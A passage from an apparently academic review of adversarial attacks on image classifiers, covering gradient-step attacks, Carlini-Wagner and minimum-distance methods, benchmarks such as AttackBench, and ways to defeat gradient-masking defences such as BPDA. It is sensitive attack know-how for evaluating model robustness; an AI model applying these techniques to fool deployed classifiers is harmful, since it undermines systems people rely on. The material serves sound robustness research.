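Critics of the sign, whose work *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) surveys, object that it throws away the gradient's magnitude. Yang and colleagues tested how much this costs on a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist PGD, using seven steps and a limit of 8/255:

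| Untargeted attack | Model's accuracy | Share of values at the edge of the ball |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signed steps | 43.19% | 86.9% |
| Raw steps, clipped to the ball each time | 44.54% | 59.1% |
| Raw steps, with an unclipped running total | 42.88% | 70.6% |

In the last version, the attacker adds up the raw steps unclipped and clips only the copy that goes into the model. Yang and colleagues conclude that repeated clipping to the ball had destroyed the magnitude information. In an unbounded attack, clipping affects only values that reach 0 or 1, so raw gradients should lose less information, although the experiments did not test this. The differences are small in any case.

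Signed steps move an image further in L2 distance because they change even pixels that hardly matter by the full amount. One signed step of 2/255 moves a 224 by 224 colour image about 3.0 if every value changes. Brendel and colleagues' median distance for ResNet-50 was 0.40, so one such step can be more than seven times as long as the shortest successful change for a typical image. The extra distance doesn't matter to an attacker who only wants the target label, but it makes the final distance a poor measure of the model's robustness.

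### Step size and optimiser

With a fixed step size, long steps cover more ground but can jump over good solutions, while with short steps the attack may run out of iterations before it reaches one. Croce and Hein found that the loss under ordinary PGD levelled off after a few steps unless the step size was extremely small, which did not give better results. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength.

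Auto-PGD, a replacement for ordinary PGD, starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points, the first after 22% of the run. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint improved the loss, or if the step size was not halved at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, it returns to the best image so far. With cross-entropy, it beat the best of six ordinary PGD variants on 32 of 43 models. The same schedule can run without an ε-ball, but the attacker must choose a new initial step, because with ε = 1 a signed step of 2ε would send every pixel with a nonzero gradient straight to 0 or 1.

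The attacker can also use a general-purpose optimiser, such as gradient descent with momentum or Adam. Momentum adds part of the previous step to the next one. Adam, a standard method for training neural networks, scales each pixel's step using running averages of that pixel's gradient and squared gradient. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, plain gradient descent, momentum and Adam found solutions of equal quality, but Adam was much faster. After 1,000 steps, it was within 5% of its best result in 92% of cases.

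Clipping to the pixel box can interfere with these methods. If a step pushes a pixel above 1 and the attacker clips it back, the optimiser's running average still contains the movement that the clipping cancelled. The attacker can instead let the stored values leave the box and clip them inside the loss. But then a stored value of 1.4 produces the same picture as 1.3, so the loss has zero derivative with respect to that value and the gradient can't bring it back.

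### How the number of steps limits the attack

An attack with no projection can still be bounded in practice. Each signed step changes a pixel by at most α. Clipping to the pixel box never takes a pixel farther from its original value, since that value is already in the box. After T steps from the original image,

$$\|x^{T} - x\|_\infty \le T\alpha$$

A random start adds at most the size of its noise.

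In the two-pixel example, an attacker who stops after two steps of 0.1 ends at (0.6, 0.5), the same point where the 0.2 ball stopped the bounded attack. Although the code sets no bound, this attack also fails because the image has not moved far enough to reach the target class.

| Step size | Number of steps | Largest possible change to a pixel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/255 | 20 | 0.08 |
| 2/255 | 20 | 0.16 |
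| 2/255 | 40 | 0.31 |
| 0.01 | 40 | 0.40 |
| 2/255 | 128 | 1 (the whole range) |

Step counts chosen for bounded attacks are often too small for unbounded ones. In their 2016 experiments, Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by one level out of 255 per step, and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. At ε = 16 this gives 20 steps, enough to reach the edge of the ε-ball with a manageable amount of computation. If a researcher removes the projection and changes nothing else, the largest possible change to a pixel rises only from 16 levels to 20.

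Tα must be at least 1 for every pixel to be able to cross the whole range. The attack may still fail, because a pixel may reverse direction or follow a gradient that does not lead to the target, but this condition removes an unintended limit on how far pixels can move. Carlini and colleagues advise doubling the number of steps and checking whether the results improve. For signed attacks without projection, an improvement may mean that the search had not converged or that the images could not yet move far enough, and more steps are the right response to either problem.

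With raw steps, the maximum distance the image can move depends on the size of the gradients as well as on α and T. When the gradients are small, a raw attack may move the image much less than a signed attack with the same α.

### Where to start and when to stop

The basic iterative method and PGD differ only in their starting point, as the 2018 competition report by Kurakin and colleagues points out, though many papers treat them as separate attacks. The basic iterative method starts at the original image, and PGD starts at a random point in the ball. An unbounded attack has no ball, so there is no obvious amount of noise to add. For attackers who care about distance, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* suggests drawing new starting points from a ball whose radius is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far. Carlini and colleagues report that random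 starts can reduce the required distortion by 10%, and that at least 10 starting points work well.

The choice of stopping rule can change both the success rate and the distortion.

#### Stop at the first success

This gives the least distortion among the successful images on the attack's path, but the target class may score only slightly higher than the next class. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that with κ = 0, a slight further change can switch the classifier back to another label.

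#### Stop at a set confidence

In the two-pixel example, the target leads by 0.4 at step three and 1.2 at step four, so an attacker who requires a lead of κ = 1 stops at step four instead of step three. With κ = 5 the attack can never stop, because no valid image gives the target a lead above 4. A researcher who counts only images that meet κ would then record a 0% success rate, even though the classifier chose the target label from step three onward.

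#### Run for a fixed number of steps

This usually builds a larger lead but adds more distortion. The attacker should test the image at every step, since the last one is not always the best. *Vulnerability Analysis of Transformer-based Optical Character Recognition to Adversarial Attacks* (2023), a study of attacks on a model that reads text in images, reports that the loss tended to rise again after a targeted attack had reached its goal. Its attack stops after five steps without improvement and returns the image with the lowest loss.

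### Rounding to 8-bit pixels

Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. The attack works with decimals, so the attacker has to multiply each value by 255 and round it before saving the image. Rounding can change a value by up to half a level, or about 0.002.

Even the small change from rounding pixel values can undo an attack that ends just past the class boundary. Suppose the two-pixel attack ends at (0.549, 0.550), where the target's logit is 0.004 higher than the original class's. Both pixels round to level 140, which makes the two logits equal. A program that breaks ties in favour of the first class then returns the original label.

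This problem can be worse for large images. An L2 change of 0.40, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, alters each value by about a quarter of a level, and rounding would restore the original image exactly. Real attacks spread their changes unevenly, so some of the changes would survive rounding. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) found that rounding could push images near the boundary back into their true class, but made almost no difference when the distortion was large.

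An unbounded attack with long steps will usually land far enough past the boundary to survive rounding, but an attack that stops at its first success may not. The attacker should therefore run the model on the rounded image and count only the successes that remain. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* counts successes this way. In its tests, when rounding weakened an attack, changing one pixel value at a time always restored it.

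Signed attacks can avoid the rounding issue by using a step size that is a whole number of levels, such as 2/255. If the original comes from an 8-bit file and the attacker adds no random noise, every image the attack produces has whole-level pixel values, and rounding changes nothing. A step of 0.01 is 2.55 levels, so rounding can still change the image.

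## Finding the nearest image assigned to the target class

A minimum-distance attack tries to find the valid image closest to the original that the model assigns to the target class. Szegedy and colleagues posed this problem. An attack that stops at its first success returns an image that may not be the closest. A short formula gives the closest image for a linear classifier, but no practical method computes it exactly for a large neural network, so attacks approximate it.

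### The exact answer for a linear classifier

Suppose each logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values, z_k = w_k·x + b_k, and the model currently outputs class y. To make t beat y, the attacker has to close the gap z_y − z_t. Among all changes of a given L2 length, the one that closes the gap fastest points along w_t − w_y, and each unit of distance in that direction removes ‖w_t − w_y‖₂ from the gap. The distance to the boundary between the two classes is therefore

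$$\frac{z_y(x) - z_t(x)}{\|w_t - w_y\|_2}$$

In the two-pixel example from the previous section, the class weights are (4, 0) and (0, 4). Their difference is (−4, 4), which has length 5.66. At the starting image the gap is 3.2 − 1.2 = 2, so the distance to the nearest boundary point, (0.55, 0.55), is 2/5.66 = 0.354. The attack with signed steps of 0.1 moved 0.424 before it succeeded, which is 20% too far, and the excess came entirely from its step size. (At the boundary itself the two logits tie, so a real attack has to go slightly further.)

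For other norms, only the denominator changes. Under L-infinity, it is the sum of the absolute weight differences, which is 8 here, so the distance is 0.25. Under L1, which sums the absolute pixel changes, it is the largest of those weight differences, 4, so the distance is 0.5. A confidence margin κ adds to the numerator. Setting κ = 1 raises the L2 distance from 0.354 to 0.530, so distances measured at different margins are not comparable.

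With more than two classes, the target class must score higher than every other class. The attacker can apply the formula to each of the other classes, and the largest result is a lower bound on the distance. The true distance may be larger, because at the point that gives this bound, the target may still score below another class, or some pixel values may fall outside the allowed range. All of these conditions are linear, so standard quadratic programming software can find the exact minimum distance.

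In a neural network, the gradient of each logit acts like the weights of a linear classifier, but it changes from one image to the next. DeepFool, an untargeted attack, treats the network as linear at the current image, steps toward the boundary predicted by this approximation, and repeats until the label changes. It is fast, but it doesn't then move the image back toward the original. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, DeepFool's average L2 distance on CIFAR-10 was 0.85, while the paper's own attack needed 0.17 to reach the easiest wrong class.

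### The Carlini-Wagner attack

That attack takes its name from the paper's two authors, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. The requirement that the model output t is a yes-or-no condition with no useful gradient, so they replace it with a penalty:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t,\; -\kappa\Big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d$$

The second term is the logit-margin loss from the previous section, computed at x + δ. The constant c sets the weight given to the label relative to the distance.

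The two-pixel example shows what c does. By symmetry, the best change has the form (−s, s). Its squared length is 2s², and it reduces the gap to 2 − 8s. With κ = 0, while the gap is positive, the attacker minimises 2s² + c(2 − 8s), which is smallest at s = 2c. If c = 0.05, the attack stops at (0.7, 0.4), where the model still outputs the original class. It reaches the boundary only when c is at least 0.125. Increasing c further doesn't move the minimum, because the penalty is zero beyond the boundary and going past it only adds distance.

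In a real network, when c is large, the first gradient steps mostly reduce the penalty and do little to limit the distance, so the search can settle on a poor solution. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, but the distance grew as c increased. They therefore use a binary search that lowers c after a success and raises it after a failure. In their comparison of losses, the search had 20 rounds of 10,000 Adam steps each, or 200,000 gradient computations for one image and one target. The smallest c that worked gave a distance within 5% of the smallest found with any c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%. The smallest distance found may still be above the true minimum.

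#### Keeping the pixels valid

Clipping pixels to the box interferes with optimisers such as Adam. The Carlini-Wagner attack avoids clipping by optimising a new variable v for each pixel value and computing the pixel as

$$x_i + \delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(v_i) + 1\big)$$

Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every v gives a valid pixel value. For example, v = 0 gives 0.5 and v = 0.69 gives 0.8. Pixels near the ends of the range respond less to changes in v. A small change in v changes a pixel of value p by 2p(1 − p) times as much, which is 50% at mid-grey but only 2% at p = 0.99. Pure black and pure white correspond to infinite values of v, so the attacker has to rescale the range slightly before starting.

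The attack works about as well if it clips the image after each step instead of using the change of variables. With random targets on MNIST, the average distance was 3.41 with this clipping and 3.47 with the change of variables. Clipping inside the loss was worse, at 4.11.

#### Other norms

The L-infinity norm depends only on the largest change, so its gradient penalises only one pixel at a time. If two pixels have nearly equal changes, the search can go back and forth between them without progress. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold, which starts at 1 and drops by 10% whenever all changes are below it. For the L0 norm, they run the L2 attack, freeze the pixel whose change contributed least to the result, and repeat with the remaining pixels until the attack fails.

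#### The original results

The L2 attack succeeded on every image in the main evaluation, which used 1,000 images per dataset. An attack counted as successful if the model assigned the target label, however much the image had been changed.

| | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |

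For ImageNet, the easiest and hardest targets come from a random sample of 100 classes. The loss comparison in the same paper gave 3.47 for random MNIST targets, so figures from the two experiments should not be mixed.

The distance depends heavily on the target. On ImageNet, the hardest target required about seven times the distance of the easiest, so an average distance is hard to interpret unless the author states how the targets were chosen.

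The most important result at the time concerned defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened probabilities of a first. Distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded every time. Distillation increased the distances to the adversarial images from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10 with random targets, far too little to support the robustness that the 0.5% rate suggested.

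The paper's results do not quite support its claim of less distortion than earlier attacks "in every case". For the easiest CIFAR-10 target, the older iterative gradient sign method had an average L-infinity distance of 0.0078, compared with 0.0092 for the new attack.

### Adjusting the distance during the run

The binary search over c takes a lot of compute because each value needs a separate run. Most later attacks either adjust c during the run or don't use it.

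The elastic-net attack (EAD) keeps the Carlini-Wagner design, except that the distance it minimises is a mixture of the L1 norm and the squared L2 norm. The squared L2 norm barely penalises a tiny change to a pixel, so a Carlini-Wagner image usually has small changes nearly everywhere. The L1 norm penalises every change in proportion to its size, however small, so EAD tends to leave unimportant pixels unchanged.

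Primal-dual gradient descent (PDGD) and ALMA, which uses an augmented Lagrangian, keep a weight like c but update it at every step. The weight rises while the image is not yet classified as the target and falls once it is, so a single run replaces the outer search.

Decoupled direction and norm (DDN) has no such weight. It stores a radius and repeats three operations:

1. Take a gradient step toward the target, after scaling the gradient to a fixed length.
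2. Rescale the total change so that its L2 length equals the radius, and clip the pixels.
3. Shrink the radius by a small percentage if the model now outputs the target, or enlarge it if not.

The gradient sets only the direction, so the steepness of the loss doesn't matter as long as the gradient isn't zero. In the two-pixel example, suppose the radius starts at 0.5 and changes by 5% at a time. After six reductions it is 0.368 and the attack still succeeds. The seventh reduces it to 0.349, the attack fails, and the radius grows back to 0.367. It then moves back and forth across the true distance of 0.354, and the attacker keeps the closest successful image.

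Fast minimum-norm (FMN) extends this idea to the L0, L1 and L-infinity norms. It stores the smallest successful change so far and moves the radius toward that size after each success. The percentage by which the radius changes also shrinks during the run, so the radius settles.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) applies FMN's rule to Auto-PGD, which normally needs a fixed norm ball. The first radius comes from the linear formula at the start of this section, with the network's gradient in place of the weight difference.

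### Starting from the target's side of the boundary

These attacks all begin at or near the original image and have to find the target class before they can measure anything. Brendel and colleagues start on the class boundary instead, at the point that their binary search from a real image of the target class finds. Let x̃ be the current point, h the logit gap z_y − z_t there, and b the gradient of h. The attack then chooses its next step s by solving

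$$\min_{s}\; \|x - \tilde{x} - s\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad h + b \cdot s = 0, \quad \tilde{x}+s \in [0,1]^d, \quad \|s\|_2^2 \le r$$

The attack picks the step that brings the image closest to the original x while keeping it on the estimated boundary and inside the pixel box. The trust region r limits the length of the step because the linear estimate of the boundary is accurate only near the current image. Only r needs tuning, since the attack has no constant c and no norm ball.

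In the two-pixel example, the attacker might start from (0.2, 0.3), which the model assigns to the target class. The class boundary is the diagonal where both pixels are equal. The binary search toward the original image at (0.8, 0.3) ends on this boundary at (0.3, 0.3), a distance of 0.5 from the original. The attack then moves along the boundary to (0.55, 0.55), which reduces the distance to 0.354.

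Brendel and colleagues compared their attack with Carlini-Wagner and DDN on six models. They tried up to 96 combinations of settings for Carlini-Wagner and repeated every run five times, so poor default settings are an unlikely explanation for the differences. The median L2 distances for targeted attacks were:

| Model | Carlini-Wagner | DDN | Boundary-following attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
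| MNIST, trained by Mądry and colleagues | 4.79 | 2.22 | 1.70 |
| MNIST, provable defence | 4.06 | 2.89 | 2.31 |
| MNIST, defensive distillation | 2.09 | 2.09 | 2.05 |
| CIFAR-10, trained by Mądry and colleagues | 1.20 | 1.19 | 1.16 |
| Small ImageNet images, logit-pairing defence | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet, undefended ResNet-50 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

The gap was wider still under L1. On the first model, EAD's median was about seven times that of the boundary-following attack.

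### Every distance is an upper bound

Like the binary search between two images, each of these attacks gives only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest successful image, because a closer one may exist. A median over many images has the same limitation. Showing that a model withstands every change up to some size requires a proof about the network, which *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* describes as substantially harder to obtain in practice.

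On MNIST, the Carlini-Wagner attack needed a distance of 4.79 on the first model, nearly three times the 1.70 that the boundary-following attack needed. On the provable defence, the distances were 4.06 and 2.31. The first model therefore ranks above the provable defence under the Carlini-Wagner attack but below it under the better attack. Because the error was large on one model and small on another, no fixed correction would have repaired the comparison.

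On the CIFAR-10 model, all three attacks agree to within 4%. This is some evidence that they are near the true minimum, though three attacks that rely on the same gradients could also all miss the same closer adversarial examples. Running several attacks and keeping the smallest distance for each image can improve the estimate with little extra compute. The result is still an upper bound on the true minimum, and it is at least as tight as the bound from any single attack.

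### Walking back without gradients

A hard-label attacker can also follow the boundary, but can't compute b. The Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues developed into their gradient-based version, uses trial and error instead. It starts from an image of the target class. Each trial takes a random sideways step that keeps the distance to the original image about the same, then a small step toward the original. The attack keeps the new image only if the model still outputs the target class.

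Many later hard-label attacks instead estimate the direction of the boundary. At a boundary point, the attacker tries many small random changes, one at a time, and records the model's label for each. The attacker then averages the changes that keep the target label and subtracts those that lose it, which gives a vector that points roughly into the target region.

The estimate is poor unless the attacker makes many queries. For a flat boundary in d dimensions and n random directions, with n much smaller than d, the cosine between the estimate and the true direction is about

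$$\sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi d}}$$

For a 224 by 224 colour image, 100 queries give a cosine of about 0.02 between the estimated and true gradient directions, which is nearly a right angle, and 10,000 queries give about 0.2. A white-box attacker gets the exact direction from one gradient computation. To improve their estimates, hard-label attacks often restrict their random changes to smooth patterns, which lowers the effective number of dimensions.

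These attacks start from an image that the classifier already assigns to the target class and accept only changes that keep that label, so their success rate is 100% after any number of queries, even for a weak attack. Only the distance from the original image after a stated number of queries shows how strong an attack is. If a hard-label paper reports a lower success rate, it has usually added a distance limit and counted only the images within it.

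### How close current attacks come

Nobody knows the true minimum distance for a large network, so researchers measure attacks against the smallest distance that any attack has found. Cinà and colleagues did this in their benchmark, AttackBench, for 102 implementations of about 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and the original authors' code. They allowed every attack the same 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. The benchmark recorded the best image found during a run, even when the attack's own code would have returned a worse one.

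Their optimality score compares areas under curves of accuracy against distance, but it can equivalently be calculated from the distances themselves. D is the largest of the best known distances over the images that the model originally classified correctly. Each of these images contributes D minus the attack's distance, or zero if the attack's distance is larger than D. The score is the sum of these contributions divided by the same sum for the best known distances.

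| Image | Best known distance | Amount below 4 | Attack's distance | Amount below 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | | 6 | | 4 |

In this made-up case the score is 4/6, or 67%, even though the attack succeeded on all four images.

#### Results from AttackBench

Averaged over the CIFAR-10 models, the best L2 attacks were DDN and Auto-PGD, both at 92.9%, followed by PDGD at 91.7% and FMN at 90.8%. Auto-PGD is a bounded attack and does not minimise distance by itself, so Cinà and colleagues ran it inside a search that doubled the norm limit after a failure, halved it after a success and then narrowed the interval. Its tie for first place suggests that the quality of the gradient steps matters more than whether the attack was designed to minimise distance. Nearly all the top attacks normalise the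 gradient, and none of the first-place attacks uses a fixed step size.

The averages don't show how much success rates vary between models. DDN scored 98% on the undefended model but 83.2% on one whose defence disrupts gradients. ALMA scored only 37.6% on that defended model, but above 98% on two others.

The software mattered as much as the algorithm. These are the results for the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model:

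| Library | Success rate | Optimality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CleverHans | 100% | 95.2% |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | 99.4% | 88.6% |
| Adversarial Library | 100% | 81.3% |
| Foolbox | 100% | 77.0% |
| TorchAttacks | 100% | 44.8% |

A researcher who looked only at the success rates would have taken these for the same attack. (All five had far fewer steps than the 200,000 in the original loss comparison, so the scores describe Carlini-Wagner on a small budget.)

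Foolbox's version of the boundary-following attack did badly on the undefended CIFAR-10 model, but probably for a reason unrelated to its method. Its L2 success rate was 5.4%, with an average of zero backward passes, and the model misclassifies about 5% of the images even without an attack. The attack succeeds by construction once it has a starting image, but the code apparently failed to find starting images and so never began to follow the boundary. On the adversarially trained model in the table above, where the attack did compute gradients, it succeeded on 81.6% of images.

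#### Combining attacks

No single attack in AttackBench found the smallest known distance for every image, which suggests using several. Scionis and colleagues worked out how to divide a fixed number of forward and backward passes among seven minimum-distance attacks. They ran the attacks with random restarts and with targeted runs toward each of the nine most likely wrong classes, and recorded the distance after every ten passes. A greedy algorithm then built each combination by repeatedly adding the run that improved the average score most per extra pass. They chose the combinations on 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others.

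The baseline is AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's standard package of four attacks. It tests one norm limit at a time, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten limits per model and interpolated between the results. The table gives average optimality on the 13 test models, and its AutoAttack column is the average of the paper's per-model figures.

| Norm | AutoAttack | Combination, 4,000 passes | Combination, 12,000 passes |
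| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.9% |
| L2 | 97.1% | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| L-infinity | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.6% |

These scores somewhat favour the combinations, because their members come from the pool that defines the best known distances and AutoAttack does not. Comparing accuracy at a fixed distance limit avoids this problem. At AutoAttack's usual L2 limits, the 12,000-pass combination reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 1.5 percentage points more than AutoAttack did. One ImageNet model had 20.3% accuracy under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the combination. Under L-infinity, where researchers have focused most of their effort, AutoAttack left accuracy 0.2 points lower than the combination did.

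The L2 combinations consist of ALMA, PDGD and the adapted Auto-PGD. DDN and FMN were excluded because they rarely found a closer image once the others had run. They could still perform well on their own.

A score of 99.6% is still relative to the pool of attacks. All of them are white-box and follow gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not faithfully evaluate defences that obscure gradients. On a model with such a defence, every distance could be far too large and the scores could still be close to 100%.

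Both benchmarks also count any wrong class as a success, even in runs that aim at a particular class. The nearest image that the model assigns to a chosen class is at least as far away as the nearest misclassified image, and usually farther, so these scores don't show how close attacks come to the minimum distance for a fixed target. A researcher can build the same kind of reference for targeted attacks by running several attacks from different starting points and keeping, for each image and target, the smallest distance at which the model outputs the target.

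## Why an unbounded attack can fail

According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and the guide by Carlini and colleagues, an unbounded attack that succeeds on only 90% of images needs improvement, because an adversarial image almost always exists for each of the other 10%. Sometimes the attacker has stopped too early. In other cases the model has masked gradients, which give the attacker no useful direction to search in.

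Masking makes adversarial images harder to find with gradients but does not move them any farther away, so a defence that depends on it fails once an attacker finds another way to search. Some defences mask gradients by design, for example by including a step that has no derivative. Gomes points out that other models learn to mask their gradients during training, with no component that obviously causes it.

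### Tests that go with the 100% rule

The same two papers list several other tests. Most compare two attacks, one of which should always do at least as well as the other.

- Many steps should beat a single step. An iterative attack that does worse than FGSM has probably got stuck.
- A larger distortion limit should never lower the success rate, because the larger ball contains every image in the smaller one.
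- A white-box attack should beat an attack that can only query the model.
- Random sampling should not find adversarial images that a gradient attack misses. *Obfuscated Gradients* suggests trying 100,000 or more random points inside the ball.
- Doubling the number of steps should not raise the success rate. If it does, the shorter run had not converged.

Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing attacks image by image. Suppose a white-box attack succeeds on 80 of 100 images and a hard-label attack succeeds on 60. If 15 of those 60 images are among the white-box attack's 20 failures, its gradient search missed at least 15 adversarial examples that a weaker attacker found, even though its average success rate is higher.

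They also warn that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient for a sound evaluation. A useless defence can pass every test, and a defence can fail a test for reasons other than masking.

### Attacks with different limits

Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks*, report results that seem to fail two of these tests. On CIFAR-10, they attacked a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The network's accuracy without an attack was 97.28%.

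| Untargeted attack | ε = 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM, one step | 22.58% | 15.98% | 13.24% | 12.67% |
| PGD, ten steps | 97.28% | 97.28% | 97.28% | 97.28% |

One-step FGSM did far better than ten-step PGD, and a larger limit did not help PGD. But FGSM could change every value by ε, while PGD had to keep the total size of its changes (the L1 norm) below ε.

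The transformer's input has 150,528 values. With a limit of 8/255, FGSM changes them by a total of about 4,700. With a limit of 64/255, PGD can change them by a total of only 0.25, which is enough to move one colour value of one pixel by 64 levels out of 255. PGD changed about 37,000 values on average, so even at the largest limit the average change per value was less than 0.002 of a level. Rounding to 8-bit pixels would restore the original image.

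The same pattern appears in the results for a logistic regression on MNIST. With ε = 0.1, FGSM cut its accuracy from 92.68% to 0.44%, while three steps of PGD left it at 92.66%. Because the model's logits are linear in the pixels, their gradients are the same at every input, so the attacks' different limits are enough to explain the gap.

PGD may also have been a poor choice for this limit. The Frank-Wolfe method, which the paper studies, spends each step's whole L1 budget on the value with the largest gradient. Ten steps at 64/255 reduced a ResNet-56's accuracy from 94.37% to 92.08% with Frank-Wolfe and to 94.19% with PGD. Korotkova and Katrutsa do not give PGD's step size, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from PGD's settings.

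Their ten-step Frank-Wolfe figures for the transformer look like a copying error. They are identical to the ResNet-56 figures at all four limits, whereas five steps on the transformer left at least 97.21%. None of these results is good evidence that the transformer masks its gradients.

### Too few steps, or a success that the software discards

A signed attack can't move any pixel farther than the number of steps times the step size. Even when that product is large enough, the attack may need more steps to converge. Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at an L-infinity limit of 8/255 generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps, but they cite a case that needed a million. An unbounded targeted attack may have to move the image much farther than those bounded attacks do.

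Plotting the loss against the number of steps for a few failed images helps separate the causes. If the loss is still falling at the end, the attacker should run the attack for longer. If it jumps up and down, a smaller step size may help. If it stays flat from the start, the gradient is probably zero or close to it, and more steps of the same kind won't help.

It also helps to run the same code on a similar model without the defence. An unbounded attack that fails there too probably has a bug or bad settings, which the attacker should fix before attributing the failure to the defence.

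*Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) describes a bug of this sort. Many attacks return the last image they produce, even if it is not adversarial and an earlier one was. It reports this behaviour in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python libraries for such attacks: Foolbox, CleverHans, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and Torchattacks. If the target is "truck" and the image is classified as "truck" at step 30 but as "ship" at step 40, the last step, the code returns the step 40 image and the researcher counts a failure.

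The fix is to test the image after every step and keep any version that is adversarial. The paper also proposes an indicator that equals 1 when the final image is not adversarial but an earlier one was, and 0 otherwise. If the indicator is 1 for many images, the attack found far more adversarial images than its reported success rate suggests.

When AutoAttack finds no adversarial image, it returns the original, which *Indicators of Attack Failure* says leads to flawed results in transfer tests. A failed attempt against the substitute model might still have fooled the second model, but the second model receives only the original image.

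### A loss whose gradient vanishes

An attack with a poor loss can fail even on an ordinary model, as the earlier comparison of losses on MNIST showed. Changing the loss usually fixes this if the logits still respond to changes in the pixels.

Some defences remove that response just before the output. Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2022), in *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness*, pass each logit z through a squashing function before the softmax. One version uses the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which always lies between 0 and 1. With this extra layer, the gradient of the targeted cross-entropy is

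$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = \big(p_k - \mathbf{1}[k=t]\big)\,\sigma(z_k)\,\big(1-\sigma(z_k)\big)$$

The first factor is the usual targeted gradient, which is large when the target class is unlikely. The product of the last two factors is almost zero when σ(z) is close to 0 or 1.

The training procedure pushes σ(z) to those extremes. On CIFAR-10, Tuna and colleagues divided z by 50 during training but not during use. For the right class, z must reach about 200 to bring σ(z/50) up to 0.98. Without the division, the derivative of σ at 200 is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The same happens at −200, where the target class is likely to be. The attacker then has no gradient for raising the target class's score or lowering the right class's.

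Standard attacks succeeded much less often against the sigmoid version. At an L-infinity limit of 6/255, the targeted basic iterative method succeeded on 68.16% of images for an ordinary model and 0.6% for the sigmoid version. The success rate of the Carlini-Wagner attack, with a stated L2 limit of 1.596, fell from 100% to 3.08%. A version that used tanh instead of the sigmoid resisted the attacks slightly better.

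Tuna and colleagues present these results as robustness, but they only tried attacks that take gradients through the squashing function. The sigmoid always rises with z, so in exact arithmetic it can't change which class scores highest. A white-box attacker can remove it while computing gradients, minimise the logit margin on z directly, and test the resulting images on the complete model. Rounding makes σ(150) and σ(200) equal, so the attacker may have to push the original class's z well down to avoid a tie. If this attack changed the label, it would show that the low success rates came from saturation.

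### Steps without a useful derivative

Other defences process the image before it reaches the classifier. Suppose the two-pixel model from the section on gradient steps, whose logits are four times the pixel values, first rounds each pixel to the nearest 0.25. The starting image (0.8, 0.3) becomes (0.75, 0.25). A tiny change to either pixel doesn't affect the rounded image, so the gradient is zero and the attack never changes the starting image, however many steps it takes.

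*Obfuscated Gradients* gets around this with *backward pass differentiable approximation* (BPDA). The attacker runs the real model forward, including the rounding, but computes the gradient as though the rounding had left the image unchanged. Signed steps of 0.1 then move the two-pixel image as before:

| Step | Image | After rounding | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (0.8, 0.3) | (0.75, 0.25) | Original class |
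| 1 | (0.7, 0.4) | (0.75, 0.5) | Original class |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | Tie |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.6) | (0.5, 0.5) | Tie |
| 4 | (0.4, 0.7) | (0.5, 0.75) | Target |

The attack succeeds one step later than it did on the model without rounding.

The method works because the rounded image stays close to the original. The same holds for many defences that try to clean up an image before classifying it. When a layer's output looks nothing like its input, the attacker needs a different smooth approximation of the layer. *Obfuscated Gradients* uses this approximation only to compute the gradient. Using it on the forward pass too made the attack much weaker or ineffective against some defences, because it then targeted a different model. BPDA's gradients are slightly wrong, so it often needs more steps than an ordinary attack.

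A defence can also be differentiable in principle and still produce useless gradients. Some defences run an optimisation loop that adjusts the input before classification, and the gradient has to pass back through every round. Over 50 rounds, the gradient shrinks by a factor of about 10¹⁵ if each round halves it, and grows by the same factor if each round doubles it.

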